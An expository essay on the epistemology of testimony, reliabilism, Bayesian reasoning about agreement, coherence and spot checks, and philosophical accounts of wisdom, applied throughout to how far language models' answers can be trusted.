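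The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued against Hume's position in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives two of his objections. First, to establish that people generally tell the truth, you would have to compare their reports with the facts, and nobody has time to do this for medicine, history and biology. Second, if you asked Bill whether Alice was right, you would need Carly to vouch for Bill, and you would still be relying on testimony. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

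Elizabeth Fricker, who is closer to Hume, added that it makes little sense to ask whether testimony in general is reliable. She would have listeners judge a particular speaker on a particular subject, since your friends are probably excellent sources on what music they like and worse ones on politics. This is much more practical, but it still seems to ask too much in some cases. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger. A three-year-old can't assess a parent's record either, though Fricker makes an exception for young children.

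Reid's followers have the opposite problem, because their view appears to permit gullibility. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or believe the notebook, and it would be silly to accept what it says. On Lackey's view, the listener needs some reason to think the speaker reliable, though it can be much weaker than Hume's followers require, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This seems the most sensible of these views, since it lets the tourist learn the way to the hotel without justifying belief in the notebook. It also means that a careful listener can fail to gain knowledge because the speaker is unreliable.

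### Objections to reliabilism

The most widely discussed objection is the generality problem. Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree in good light, and each of these has a different success rate. The view needs a way to choose which rate decides whether he is justified. A broad description groups his clear view with glimpses in fog. If the description is so narrow that it fits only this one belief, the success rate is either 100% or zero, and calling the process reliable just means that the belief is true.

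Some replies draw on psychology. Jack Lyons, for instance, identifies the process with the mental procedure that produced the belief and any conditions that affect how that procedure works, such as the lighting. The colour of Smith's socks is excluded because it doesn't affect his vision. Erik Olsson appeals instead to how ordinary people classify things. People asked to name a picture of a labrador nearly always say "dog", not "animal" or "labrador", and he suggests that they would agree just as readily that Smith formed his belief by seeing. Experiments by Martin Jönsson support him. Participants who watched clips of people reaching conclusions largely agreed on how to describe the process, and they tended to call a belief justified when they thought the process was reliable.

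Goldman later argued that the problem is not unique to knowledge. A spectator who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it. Goldman is surely right about that, but his reply works best when there is a long record of similar attempts. It helps less with a new kind of question, where people may disagree about which earlier attempts were similar.

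Laurence BonJour raised a different worry in 1980. He imagined Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that it is possible. One day the true belief that the President is in New York simply comes to him. Goldman's rule seems to make this belief justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't. Discussing a related case, the *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's theory of knowledge* explains that a person who accepts such a belief is behaving irresponsibly, however reliable the power may be.

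Goldman replied that people judge beliefs by comparing them with a mental list of methods they approve or disapprove of. Clairvoyance resembles other methods on the disapproved list, so they judge Norman harshly even after hearing that his power works. This explains the reaction but leaves open whether it is correct. Lyons instead proposes changing the theory so that an unreasoned belief is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, as human vision did. Readers naturally imagine that Norman's power appeared overnight, perhaps after an accident. Goldman had made a similar concession in 1976, when he added that the tendency to form a belief must have "an appropriate genesis", though he admitted he couldn't say exactly what that was.

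A third difficulty, known as bootstrapping, arises from the driver who certified a fuel gauge by its own readings. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel called her Roxanne. If the gauge works, reading it is a reliable process, and so are the simple inferences by which she concludes that it has been right every time. Reliabilism therefore seems to approve of every step towards an absurd result. Some philosophers answer that her successes are no evidence, because she would have counted any reading as a success. Others point out that the problem affects any theory that lets people use a source before they have established that it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution. Still, a ban on tests that nobody could fail is useful in practice, because it rules out certifying a language model by asking it whether its answers are true and counting each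 "yes" as a success.

### Which process, and on which topic?

Applying reliabilism to a language model brings back the generality problem, because one first has to say what the process is. "Producing text" is far too broad, since it includes fiction, and "answering factual questions" is still broad. Lyons's approach would identify the process by the mechanism inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add two numbers. Those paths would count as one process and recalling a date from a single obituary as another, even if both answers appeared in the same reply and the same confident tone. An ordinary user would make a similar distinction between working something out, remembering it and looking it up.

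Success rates can differ widely between kinds of question. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 questions from each of three tests, without any supporting material. It got 94% right on trivia, 73% on science and 24% on mathematical word problems. The average, about 64%, doesn't describe its reliability on any of the three. The model's stated confidence averaged about 92% on each test, so it didn't reflect these differences. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so these figures are out of date, but they illustrate Fricker's point about friends, music and politics. A model's reliability depends on the kind of question, so a user needs to know how reliable it is on the kind they are asking.

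Reliability also changes over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, and the philosopher Matthew Frise has asked which period should count when we judge a belief based on a forecast. A language model can instead become less reliable. If its parameters stay fixed, its answers about who holds an office will get worse as officeholders change, while its answers about the location of Paris will not.

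### Can a language model know things, or tell people things?

If reliability is enough, a model could know that Paris is in France. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, take a similar position. They cite Goldman to support the view that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or having intentions, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They don't claim that such systems have beliefs, and they think the effects on people matter more for their purposes.

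Angjelin Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, agrees that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard and that knowledge requires reliable processes, but he denies that reliability is enough. He reserves the highest standard for reflective knowledge, in which the knower has access to the reasons for a belief and can assess them. For example, someone can apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly by trusting that it works, without following the proof that shows why it is true. Hila argues that societies can rely on so much of this trust only because somebody has worked through the reasons. In his view, language models pass on information that people have already justified, and people who rely on them too heavily may stop doing the work of justification on which everyone else depends.

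Hila's worry about people doesn't depend on his being right about models. His description of what models do is less convincing now, because many of the proofs that OpenAI posted in October 2026 solved open problems, so the model could not have been passing on results that people had already established. One can still deny that the model grasped its reasons, but that is now a claim about its inner workings, not about where its answers came from. Hila's standard is also demanding for people, since few of us could give the reasons behind most of what we learned at school. He allows for this by letting people defer to sources whose reliability they have assessed. A person who has never followed a proof can therefore also be justified in relying on the theorem, though without the reflective knowledge that Hila values.

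Whether a model can give testimony is a separate question. Some philosophers hold that to tell someone something is to offer them an assurance, and that the listener's belief is justified partly because the speaker intended to give that assurance. Marchal and colleagues report that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as people do. If those scholars are right, a model's answer would not be testimony in this sense. *Testimonial knowledge* describes testimony more broadly, as including acts of communication "intended or taken to convey information", and users do take a model's answers that way.

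The label may matter less than it seems. Lackey imagines Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, but if you and Evelyn are equally good judges of what people say, it is hard to see why your belief would be any better than hers. A user could likewise learn something from a model's answer even if it comes with no assurance.

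A speaker also apparently doesn't have to believe a claim to pass on knowledge of it. In another of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher called Stella has read textbooks on evolution and teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. A model without beliefs might pass on knowledge in the same way. In both cases, the source has to be reliable. Sanford Goldberg argues that if the original witness wasn't quite justified, a listener's belief isn't quite justified either, even if the listener did everything right. If a model repeats a whaler's guess about the polar ice, its users are no better off than the people the whaler told.

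It is harder to say whether the model itself knows what it repeats. Lackey also describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, because no evidence against Kevin's word would have changed his mind. A model that absorbed whatever its corpus repeated, and could not be moved by contrary evidence, would be in Quinn's position, right about Paris because its corpus was right.

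Lackey's divided standard again seems a reasonable guide for users. The model has to be reliable on the subject, and the user needs some reason to think it is. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Epistemic Alignment* that people who accept answers without citations are in effect following Reid, since they trust the model unless they have a reason not to. They also mention an experiment in which citations increased users' trust even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. A citation that nobody opens is therefore a poor reason for trust. A record of how often the model is right on similar questions would be a better reason, but hardly any user has such a record for questions like a private person's birthday.

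## How agreement, coherence and spot checks separate true claims from false

A reader with no record of a source's past answers can still see whether other sources agree with it, whether its claims fit together, and whether a few of them prove true when checked. The reader can also ask how plausible a claim was before anyone made it. These methods cover far more claims than anyone could check one by one, but they all depend on assumptions about where errors come from.

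### Agreement between sources

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a report should change someone's confidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 1% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 99, and when a report comes in,

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false).

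Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. It says yes 80% of the time when the answer is yes and 20% of the time when the answer is no, so a yes from it multiplies the odds by 4. If a claim started with a 1% chance of being true, that yes raises its odds to 4 to 99, a chance of about 4%. If two more such sources independently say yes, the odds rise to 64 to 99, or about 39%. The claim is still more likely to be false than true, even though three fairly good sources agree, because it was so improbable to begin with.

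Sources report independently if, once we know whether the claim is true, one source's report gives us no further clue to what another will say. If the second and third sources merely copied the first, they would have repeated its yes whether or not it was right, so their reports multiply the odds by 1, and the chance that the claim is true stays at about 4%. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, credits Goldman with showing that witnesses who only copy add nothing.

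Most questions have more than two possible answers, which makes agreement much stronger evidence. Suppose a source's errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. The source is still wrong 20% of the time, but it gives any particular wrong answer only 2% of the time. Its report now multiplies the odds by 80/2, or 40, and three matching independent reports multiply them by 64,000.

| Three matching reports of a claim that started at 1% | Chance that it is true |
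|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, two sources copied the first | 4% |
| Yes-or-no question, independent sources | 39% |
| Ten wrong answers, two sources copied the first | 29% |
| Ten wrong answers, independent sources, scattered errors | 99.8% |

There are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so accurate reports usually agree with each other more than mistaken ones do. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this point in 1946 about unreliable witnesses who tell the same story. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes, he compares their agreeing on a falsehood to drawing the one white marble from a huge lot several times in a row.

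Errors that share a cause tend to match. Three people who misremember a birthday will probably give different dates, but if they all read the same misprint, they will give the same wrong date. A popular misconception also leads people to the same wrong answer, even if they don't copy each other. If everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, three reports of that answer are only as strong as evidence as they would be for a yes-or-no question. Researchers have tested this contrast by training language models on text with scattered errors and on text with consistent ones.

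Even a slight suspicion of copying weakens the evidence a lot. If there is a 5% chance that the other two sources copied the first, three matching reports raise the probability of the claim to about 84%, not 99.8%. Adding sources can make this worse. With the same 5% chance that everyone copied the first source, ten matching reports leave the probability at only about 59%. Ten independent sources that are each wrong a fifth of the time would seldom all agree, so perfect agreement among ten sources suggests copying.

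### Majority votes

Sources often disagree, and an obvious response is to go with the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this is a good idea for a choice between two answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he showed that if voters all have the same chance of being right, above one half, and are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

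A majority of three is right when all three voters are right or exactly two are. If each has a chance *p* of being right, the majority's chance is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The effect reverses when voters are wrong more often than right, so if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

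Keeping the voters apart doesn't make them independent. Jurors who never speak to each other may all have heard the same lying witness or sat in the same hot courtroom, so they will tend to be right or wrong in the same trials. Suppose the evidence is fair in 90% of trials, where each juror is right 80% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right only 20% of the time. A single juror is right in 74% of all trials. A very large jury would get nearly all the fair trials right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it would be right about 90% of the time, and adding more jurors could not raise its accuracy above 90%.

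The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches roughly this conclusion too. It accepts that larger groups can be more reliable but calls the idea of an infallible crowd untenable. The same limit applies to asking a language model a question a hundred times and taking its most common answer. That can remove random slips, but not an error the model learned from its corpus. Other models that learned from much the same text may share the error.

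### Claims that fit together

Reports that say different things can still support each other by fitting together. Philosophers call this kind of fit coherence. In one of Olsson's examples, three dubious witnesses give evidence about a robbery. One says that John was at the scene, another that he has a gun, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account shortly after the robbery. Each report is weak evidence alone, but the three fit together so well that most people would suspect John.

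Laurence BonJour, who invented the clairvoyant Norman, argued in 1985 that coherence justifies our beliefs in general. His theory was meant to answer the regress problem, in which every belief seems to need support from another. BonJour thought that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a particular belief is justified by belonging to a system that is coherent enough. For him, coherence required the beliefs to be consistent, to support one another, and to leave few anomalies unexplained. He also relied especially on beliefs that simply come to us, as in perception, to keep the system connected to the world.

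BonJour supported this with Lewis's example of witnesses. He argued that if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement among them leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if nobody had any reason to trust them individually. Lewis had denied this because he thought coherence could strengthen existing credibility but could not create it.

Bayes' rule supports Lewis. A worthless witness is equally likely to make a report whether it is true or false, so each report multiplies the odds by 1, and adding more such reports leaves the odds unchanged. If three people guess a stranger's birthday at random and all say 4 May, their agreement is equally unlikely whether or not the birthday is 4 May. Olsson proves the general result for independent reports, including reports of different claims. Michael Huemer had published an earlier proof of this kind but later changed his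 mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he argues that it doesn't, and he proposes weaker definitions of independence and of a report that carries no weight by itself. His definitions make BonJour's position consistent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they don't show it to be true, and BonJour gradually moved away from it.

Fiction shows that claims can agree without being true when they are not independent. Olsson observes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality. A careful novelist makes sure that a character's age always matches her birthday, the train times fit the alibi, and every clue has an explanation. Another novelist could write an equally coherent book that contradicts the first. The agreement within each book comes from one person who was trying to produce it, so it is no evidence that the characters existed. Lewis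 made the same point about witnesses who meet beforehand to get their story straight.

Suppose, then, that the witnesses are independent and each deserves a little trust. One would expect a more coherent set of reports to be more likely to be true, other things being equal. To test this, philosophers first tried to measure coherence. One measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed separately, divides the chance that both of two claims are true by the chance that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the chance that both are true by what it would be if they were unrelated:

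overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Overlap and Shogenji's measure can disagree about how coherent a set of claims is. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses both say "John did it", and another two both say "John, Paul or Mary did it". Both pairs have an overlap of 1, because the witnesses in each pair agree completely. Shogenji's measure gives 10 for the first pair and about 3.3 for the second, because agreement on one name is less likely to happen by chance.

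*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) identifies a problem that arises whichever measure of coherence is best. It compares two sets of three claims. Before anyone reports the claims, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how many claims are likely to be false. Independent and equally reliable sources then report every claim. A good source is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, and a poor source is twice as likely.

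| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from good sources | 61% | 65% |
| Chance that all are true after reports from poor sources | 17% | 15% |

Good sources seldom report falsehoods, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in set A. Poor sources could easily be wrong twice, which favours A because two of the claims in set B are probably false. So B is more likely to be true if the sources are good, and A if they are poor. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, not on who reported them, so it must rank the sets the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true at some level of source reliability.

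Olsson published a related result in 2005, about two witnesses who make the same report. In his version, there is only some chance that the witnesses are reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for any coherence measure that gives different scores to different cases of this kind, that chance can be set so that the more coherent case is less likely to be true. So no such measure can guarantee that more coherence means a higher probability of truth, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible.

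Coherence is still useful despite these results. Bovens and Hartmann show that the ranking works for pairs of reports when both pairs start out equally probable, and they suspect that the mistake is to expect any two larger sets to have a definite order. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) ran simulations with random sets of two to seven claims, counting a set as true only if every claim in it was true. Four measures of coherence told true sets from false ones with average AUROC scores of roughly 0.56 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so coherence was a useful but weak hint of truth. These scores also depended on every claim having some support from a true piece of evidence. Hartmann and Trpin added this condition because false stories, such as fairy tales, can also be coherent.

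If two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, and a reader can know this without trusting either source. Finding out which one usually takes outside evidence.

### Spot checks

Even the figure of 80% for a source's reliability has to come from somewhere, and the usual way to get it is to check some of the source's claims. A small sample can go a long way. Suppose a share *p* of the claims in a large collection is false. A claim picked at random is true with a chance of 1 − *p*, so *n* random checks all come out clean with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that could reasonably produce a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

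(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That is, if more than 1% of the claims were false, fewer than 5% of samples of that size would contain no errors.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. If a surgeon has done 60 operations without a disaster, the record is still compatible with a risk of up to 5%. *Rule of three (statistics)* applies the rule to parachutes. If 300 open in random tests, almost 1 in 100 might still fail.

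The same 300 checks give almost the same bound for a million claims or a billion, so sampling takes far less work than checking everything. But a million claims with a 1% error rate would still include 10,000 falsehoods, and the result doesn't identify any of them. A single error among the 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The checker also has to recognise errors, and if it misses half of them, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

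*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises relying on this bound alone. Someone who knows how similar parachutes have performed should combine that knowledge with the new tests. Treating the cautious upper limit as the real risk can lead to bad decisions.

The arithmetic works only if every claim is equally likely to be checked. If a collection has 900,000 claims about geography, all true, and 100,000 claims about private birthdays, half of which are false, the overall error rate is 5%. Three hundred random checks would miss every error about once in five million attempts. But a checker who has an atlas and no birth registers might check only the geography, and would then never find an error. People make a similar mistake when they test a chatbot on subjects they know well and then trust it about obscure ones.

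A deceiver can get past even random checks by telling the truth about nearly everything and lying once, where the lie benefits them. If one of 10,000 claims is a lie, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of hitting it. A reader who finds no errors can correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the claims are false and still lose their savings to the one that is. A swindler can also be honest for months, while the victim is checking, and start lying afterwards, so the early claims are not a fair sample of the later ones. It helps to choose the checks only after the source has committed to its claims, and to check every claim that a lot depends on.

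### Surprising claims

Hume's essay on miracles is the classic argument for taking starting odds seriously. To decide whether to believe a report of an unusual event, Hume compares how surprising the event would be with how surprising it would be for the testimony to be false, and rejects "the greater miracle".

Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of having happened, and a witness who is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions says it did. That testimony multiplies the odds by 99, which raises the chance to only about 1 in 10,000, so the witness is much more likely to be wrong than right. If two more independent witnesses of the same quality agree, the chance rises to about 49%, and a fourth brings it to about 99%.

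Testimony can therefore establish very surprising things, and Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, notes that Hume did not deny this. Hume objected to using miracle reports as the foundation of a religion. He even says people should believe that the whole earth was dark for eight days in 1600 if writers in every language and travellers from every country agreed that it had happened. Copying or a shared motive could not easily explain such wide agreement.

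A claim can be improbable without being surprising in Hume's sense. The chance that a stranger was born on 4 May is about 1 in 365, but that is no reason to doubt an obituary that gives this date. If the newspaper gets 95% of dates right and its misprints scatter evenly over the other 364 days, a reader can be 95% confident in the date it prints. The low chance that the stranger was born on 4 May is offset by the low chance that a misprint would land on that date. A report of a man rising from the dead is different, because people who make up or misunderstand such events don't pick them at random from a million equally unremarkable alternatives.

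Hume's rule wrongly rejects a true report when the listener's experience is a poor guide to the case. The Indian prince who didn't believe in frost may have lived through 20,000 days without any. If those days were a random sample of the world's weather, the rule for spot checks would imply that frost occurs on fewer than about 3 days in 20,000. But he spent them all in a hot country, so they gave him little reason to doubt what travellers said about the north. A language model that judged today's news by what was normal in its corpus could likewise reject a true report of an unprecedented event.

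A listener can also go wrong by treating each report as if it were the first. Suppose a claim starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and each independent report multiplies its odds by 10. One report raises the probability to only about 1%, so doubt is still reasonable, but four raise it to about 91%. Someone who dismisses and forgets each report starts again from 1 in 1,000 every time, and will never believe the claim however many people confirm it. The same is true of anyone who gives the claim no chance at all, because multiplying zero odds by any number still gives zero.

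## The view that wisdom is knowing the limits of one's knowledge

Nobody can check everything they read, but a careful reader can keep track of which claims they have grounds for and which they have merely picked up. The third answer is that wisdom means doing this well. This standard is less demanding than Clifford's, because people may hold any number of unchecked claims as long as they don't mistake them for knowledge. Both the idea and the best-known argument against it go back to Plato's portrait of Socrates.

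### Socrates and the oracle

The *Apology* is Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial in 399 BC. In it, Socrates explains how he made so many enemies. His friend Chaerephon had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess said nobody was. This puzzled Socrates, who didn't think he was wise at all, so he set out to test the oracle by looking for someone wiser.

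Socrates started with a politician whose reputation for wisdom he found undeserved. He decided that neither of them knew anything worthwhile, but that the politician thought he did, which made Socrates slightly wiser. The poets had written fine things but could explain them no better than a bystander could. The craftsmen did know things that Socrates didn't, but they assumed that skill in a trade also made them wise about the most important matters. He concluded that the wisest person is one who sees, as he did, that human wisdom is worth very little.

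Socrates criticises people for thinking they know things they don't. The craftsmen had this fault even though they knew more than he did. People often summarise his view as "I know that I know nothing", but he doesn't say that, and later in the speech he says he does know that injustice is wrong.

It isn't obvious how Socrates could examine poets and politicians without being an expert in their subjects. In Plato's dialogues he mostly gets people to contradict themselves. This proves that something they believe is false, but it wouldn't expose a pretender whose claims were consistent.

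### Telling a doctor from a pretender

Plato takes up this problem in another dialogue, the *Charmides*, about a virtue that translators usually call temperance or moderation and that includes a sensible view of oneself. Socrates' companion Critias proposes that temperance is self-knowledge, and then that it is knowledge of knowledge and of its absence. Someone who had it could tell what he knew from what he didn't, and could test other people in the same way. Socrates attacks this idea, though it sounds much like what he praised in the *Apology*.

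In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates first doubts that knowledge of knowledge is possible, since sight, for example, sees colours and not itself. He then grants for the sake of argument that it exists, and asks what it would allow someone to do. Critias thinks that anyone who had it would automatically know what he knows. Socrates replies that we know about health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's art. Someone who had only knowledge of knowledge could tell that he knew something, but not what it was.

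The same problem arises when he examines someone else. Suppose he wants to find out whether a man who claims to be a doctor is one. Questions about knowledge in general won't help, because a doctor's subject is health and disease. The examiner has to judge whether what the man says about medical cases is true and whether what he does in them is right. According to Socrates, only someone who knows medicine can do that, so the examiner would have to be a doctor as well as temperate.

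This removes most of the proposal's appeal. Socrates and Critias had hoped for a city in which people did only what they knew how to do and left the rest to those who knew, so that nobody made mistakes. But people can leave a task to someone who knows how to do it only if they can identify that person. Socrates suggests that the knowledge of knowledge might have a smaller benefit, helping people to learn other subjects and to test others more reliably in subjects they have already learned themselves. He then doubts that even the city without mistakes would be such a blessing, and later argues that medicine and the other skills do us good only if we also know good from bad.

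The argument counts against trying to make a language model wise by adding a general habit of doubt. A model that doubted everything equally would be useless, and a model needs to know some medicine to doubt the right medical claims. The smaller benefit would still be worth having, since a model already knows something about most subjects and could use what it knows to judge where its knowledge is weak.

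### How a novice can choose an expert

The best reply to Socrates comes from the reliabilist Alvin Goldman. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, he considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman thinks the novice has five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the agreement of other experts.

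A novice can't follow the technical parts of the arguments but can sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection and the other keeps avoiding them. Goldman admits this is weak evidence, since people can learn to sound quick and confident.

Experts who merely copy a leader add no evidence, but Goldman points out that experts don't have to be completely independent for their agreement to count. Suppose a follower always agrees with the leader when the leader is right and agrees 80% of the time when the leader is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the leader is right by 100/80, or 1.25, so it adds a little evidence.

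An expert's credentials show that people who know the subject approved their training. The expert's interests can also matter a great deal. In 1999 Friedberg and colleagues reviewed economic studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Socrates would ask how a novice could tell that an expert had been right. Goldman answers that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, an ordinary person can't check the calculation, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can see whether the eclipse happens.

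This answers much of Plato's objection. Patients can usually tell whether their pain has gone, so people who know no medicine can partly judge a doctor's results. But many patients get better without treatment, and an excellent surgeon may lose more patients than a mediocre one because she takes the hardest cases. Allowing for these possibilities takes some medical knowledge. Goldman's novice also has to know which universities are respectable and who paid for a study. Plato therefore seems right that knowing about knowledge is not enough, but his Socrates goes too far in saying that only a doctor can expose an impostor. Picking the right expert also doesn't show a novice which of the expert's claims are true.

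A language model can apply several of these tests to text. It can detect an unanswered objection or a declared interest, and it can compare a prediction with a later report of what happened if it has read both. That report is also testimony, but it may come from someone with no stake in the prediction. Researchers apply the track-record test to the model when they compare its stated confidence with how often it is right, and the model could also apply the test to itself.

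### What else wisdom might require

Few philosophers now think that humility is enough for wisdom. The philosopher Sharon Ryan notes that many people who believe they are not wise are right. A stricter version of the view requires a wise person to think they know something when, and only when, they do know it. But someone who knows very little, and is aware of it, could meet this standard. The simple program that Kalai and colleagues describe also comes close to meeting it, since it answers questions from a list or with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

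Other philosophers therefore define wisdom partly by what a wise person understands. For Robert Nozick, wisdom is what you need to understand to live well and cope with the central problems of human life. Aristotle had a similar idea of practical wisdom and thought it required experience. He observed that young people can become good at geometry but don't seem to become wise, because wisdom deals with particular situations, which take time to become familiar with. He also held that nobody can be practically wise without being good, since skill at reaching bad goals is mere cleverness.

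Dennis Whitcomb disagrees with Aristotle that a wise person must be good. Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul, knows what advice would help people live well and what advice would ruin them, and he chooses to ruin them. Whitcomb thinks he could still be wise. Whitcomb also argues that a wise person who fell into a deep depression would no longer live well but would still be wise.

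Mixed accounts combine several of these conditions. Sharon Ryan once held that a wise person has wide knowledge, knows how to live well, succeeds in living well, and has few unjustified beliefs. She later replaced knowledge with justified belief, partly because much of what ancient thinkers believed has turned out to be false.

| Account of wisdom | Does it require verified data? | What might an AI lack? |
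|---|---|---|
| Humility | No, if one treats unchecked claims as unchecked | Perhaps only a steady habit of admitting ignorance |
| Accuracy about one's own knowledge | Not for every claim, but one needs some way of learning where one is reliable | The same habit, applied correctly to each subject |
| Knowing how to live well | No, but one's beliefs about living well must be true | Experience and, for Aristotle, good character |
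| Sharon Ryan's later mixed account | No, but one's beliefs must be justified and few may be unjustified | A commitment to living reasonably and improving one's beliefs |

None of these accounts requires people to verify all their data, so unchecked training text doesn't by itself rule out wisdom. The accounts that require experience, aims or character are a more serious obstacle. A model is trained on descriptions of far more lives than any person could live, which may partly meet the requirement for experience. But most of its training text is what people chose to write down, and it hasn't had to live with the results of its own decisions. It also isn't clear what it would mean for a program to live well, though on Whitcomb's view a program could be wise if it knew how people should live and could advise them.

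Aristotle's remark about young geometers fits some current systems rather well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most feedback on the model was negative.

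### Machines that manage their own strategies

Psychologists tend to treat wisdom as a set of skills, which makes it easier to ask whether a machine has them. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't settle, such as those involving values with no common scale or possible outcomes that nobody can list in advance. One of their examples is Daphne, a leading heart specialist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history.

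They divide wise thinking into two levels. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself, and include rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst case" and stories about what might happen. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They have three jobs:

- finding out whether one has the information a strategy needs
- choosing between strategies that give conflicting advice
- checking the result, in case a strategy that usually works has produced nonsense.

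Trusting her own judgement and trusting someone better informed are both reasonable rules, and Daphne's wisdom lies in seeing which one suits the case. Her example also shows how Plato and Goldman can both be partly right. A receptionist could see that the colleague has spent more time with the patient, but only a doctor could see whether the colleague's conclusion makes sense.

Johnson and colleagues thought that AI systems were particularly weak at metacognition. They cited research from 2024 in which language models invented answers when they should have admitted ignorance, and misjudged their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They suggested that this happens partly because models do little explicit planning as they write, and partly because developers usually train them by scoring their outputs, so an answer can earn a high score for the wrong reasons. The first explanation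 is somewhat weaker now that many models reason at length and reconsider before they answer, but the second still applies wherever the scorer sees only the answer.

One of their suggested remedies is for developers to label each source in the training data with an estimate of its reliability, which the system would lower when information from that source led to errors or contradictions. This automates Goldman's use of track records, but the system would still need some outside results to decide which of two conflicting sources to rate lower.

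Johnson and colleagues propose testing models first on tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. In these tasks, a person reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and raters score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance. A model would need new and more detailed dilemmas, because the published ones may be in its training data. Some dilemmas should concern the model's own position, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Raters should mark the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Other models could do the marking if their scores agreed with people's, though a model being tested might score well because it has learned what humble reasoning sounds like, without being any better at recognising its limits. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace experience with real decisions, so they recommend introducing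 such systems slowly.

It also suggests that wiser machines might care more about the common good, because people with good metacognition tend to. This link may not hold for machines, because people who reason well about their own thinking have usually also grown up among others and depended on them. Mephistopheles is at least a conceivable example of good metacognition without concern for the common good.

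### Judging where there is no answer key

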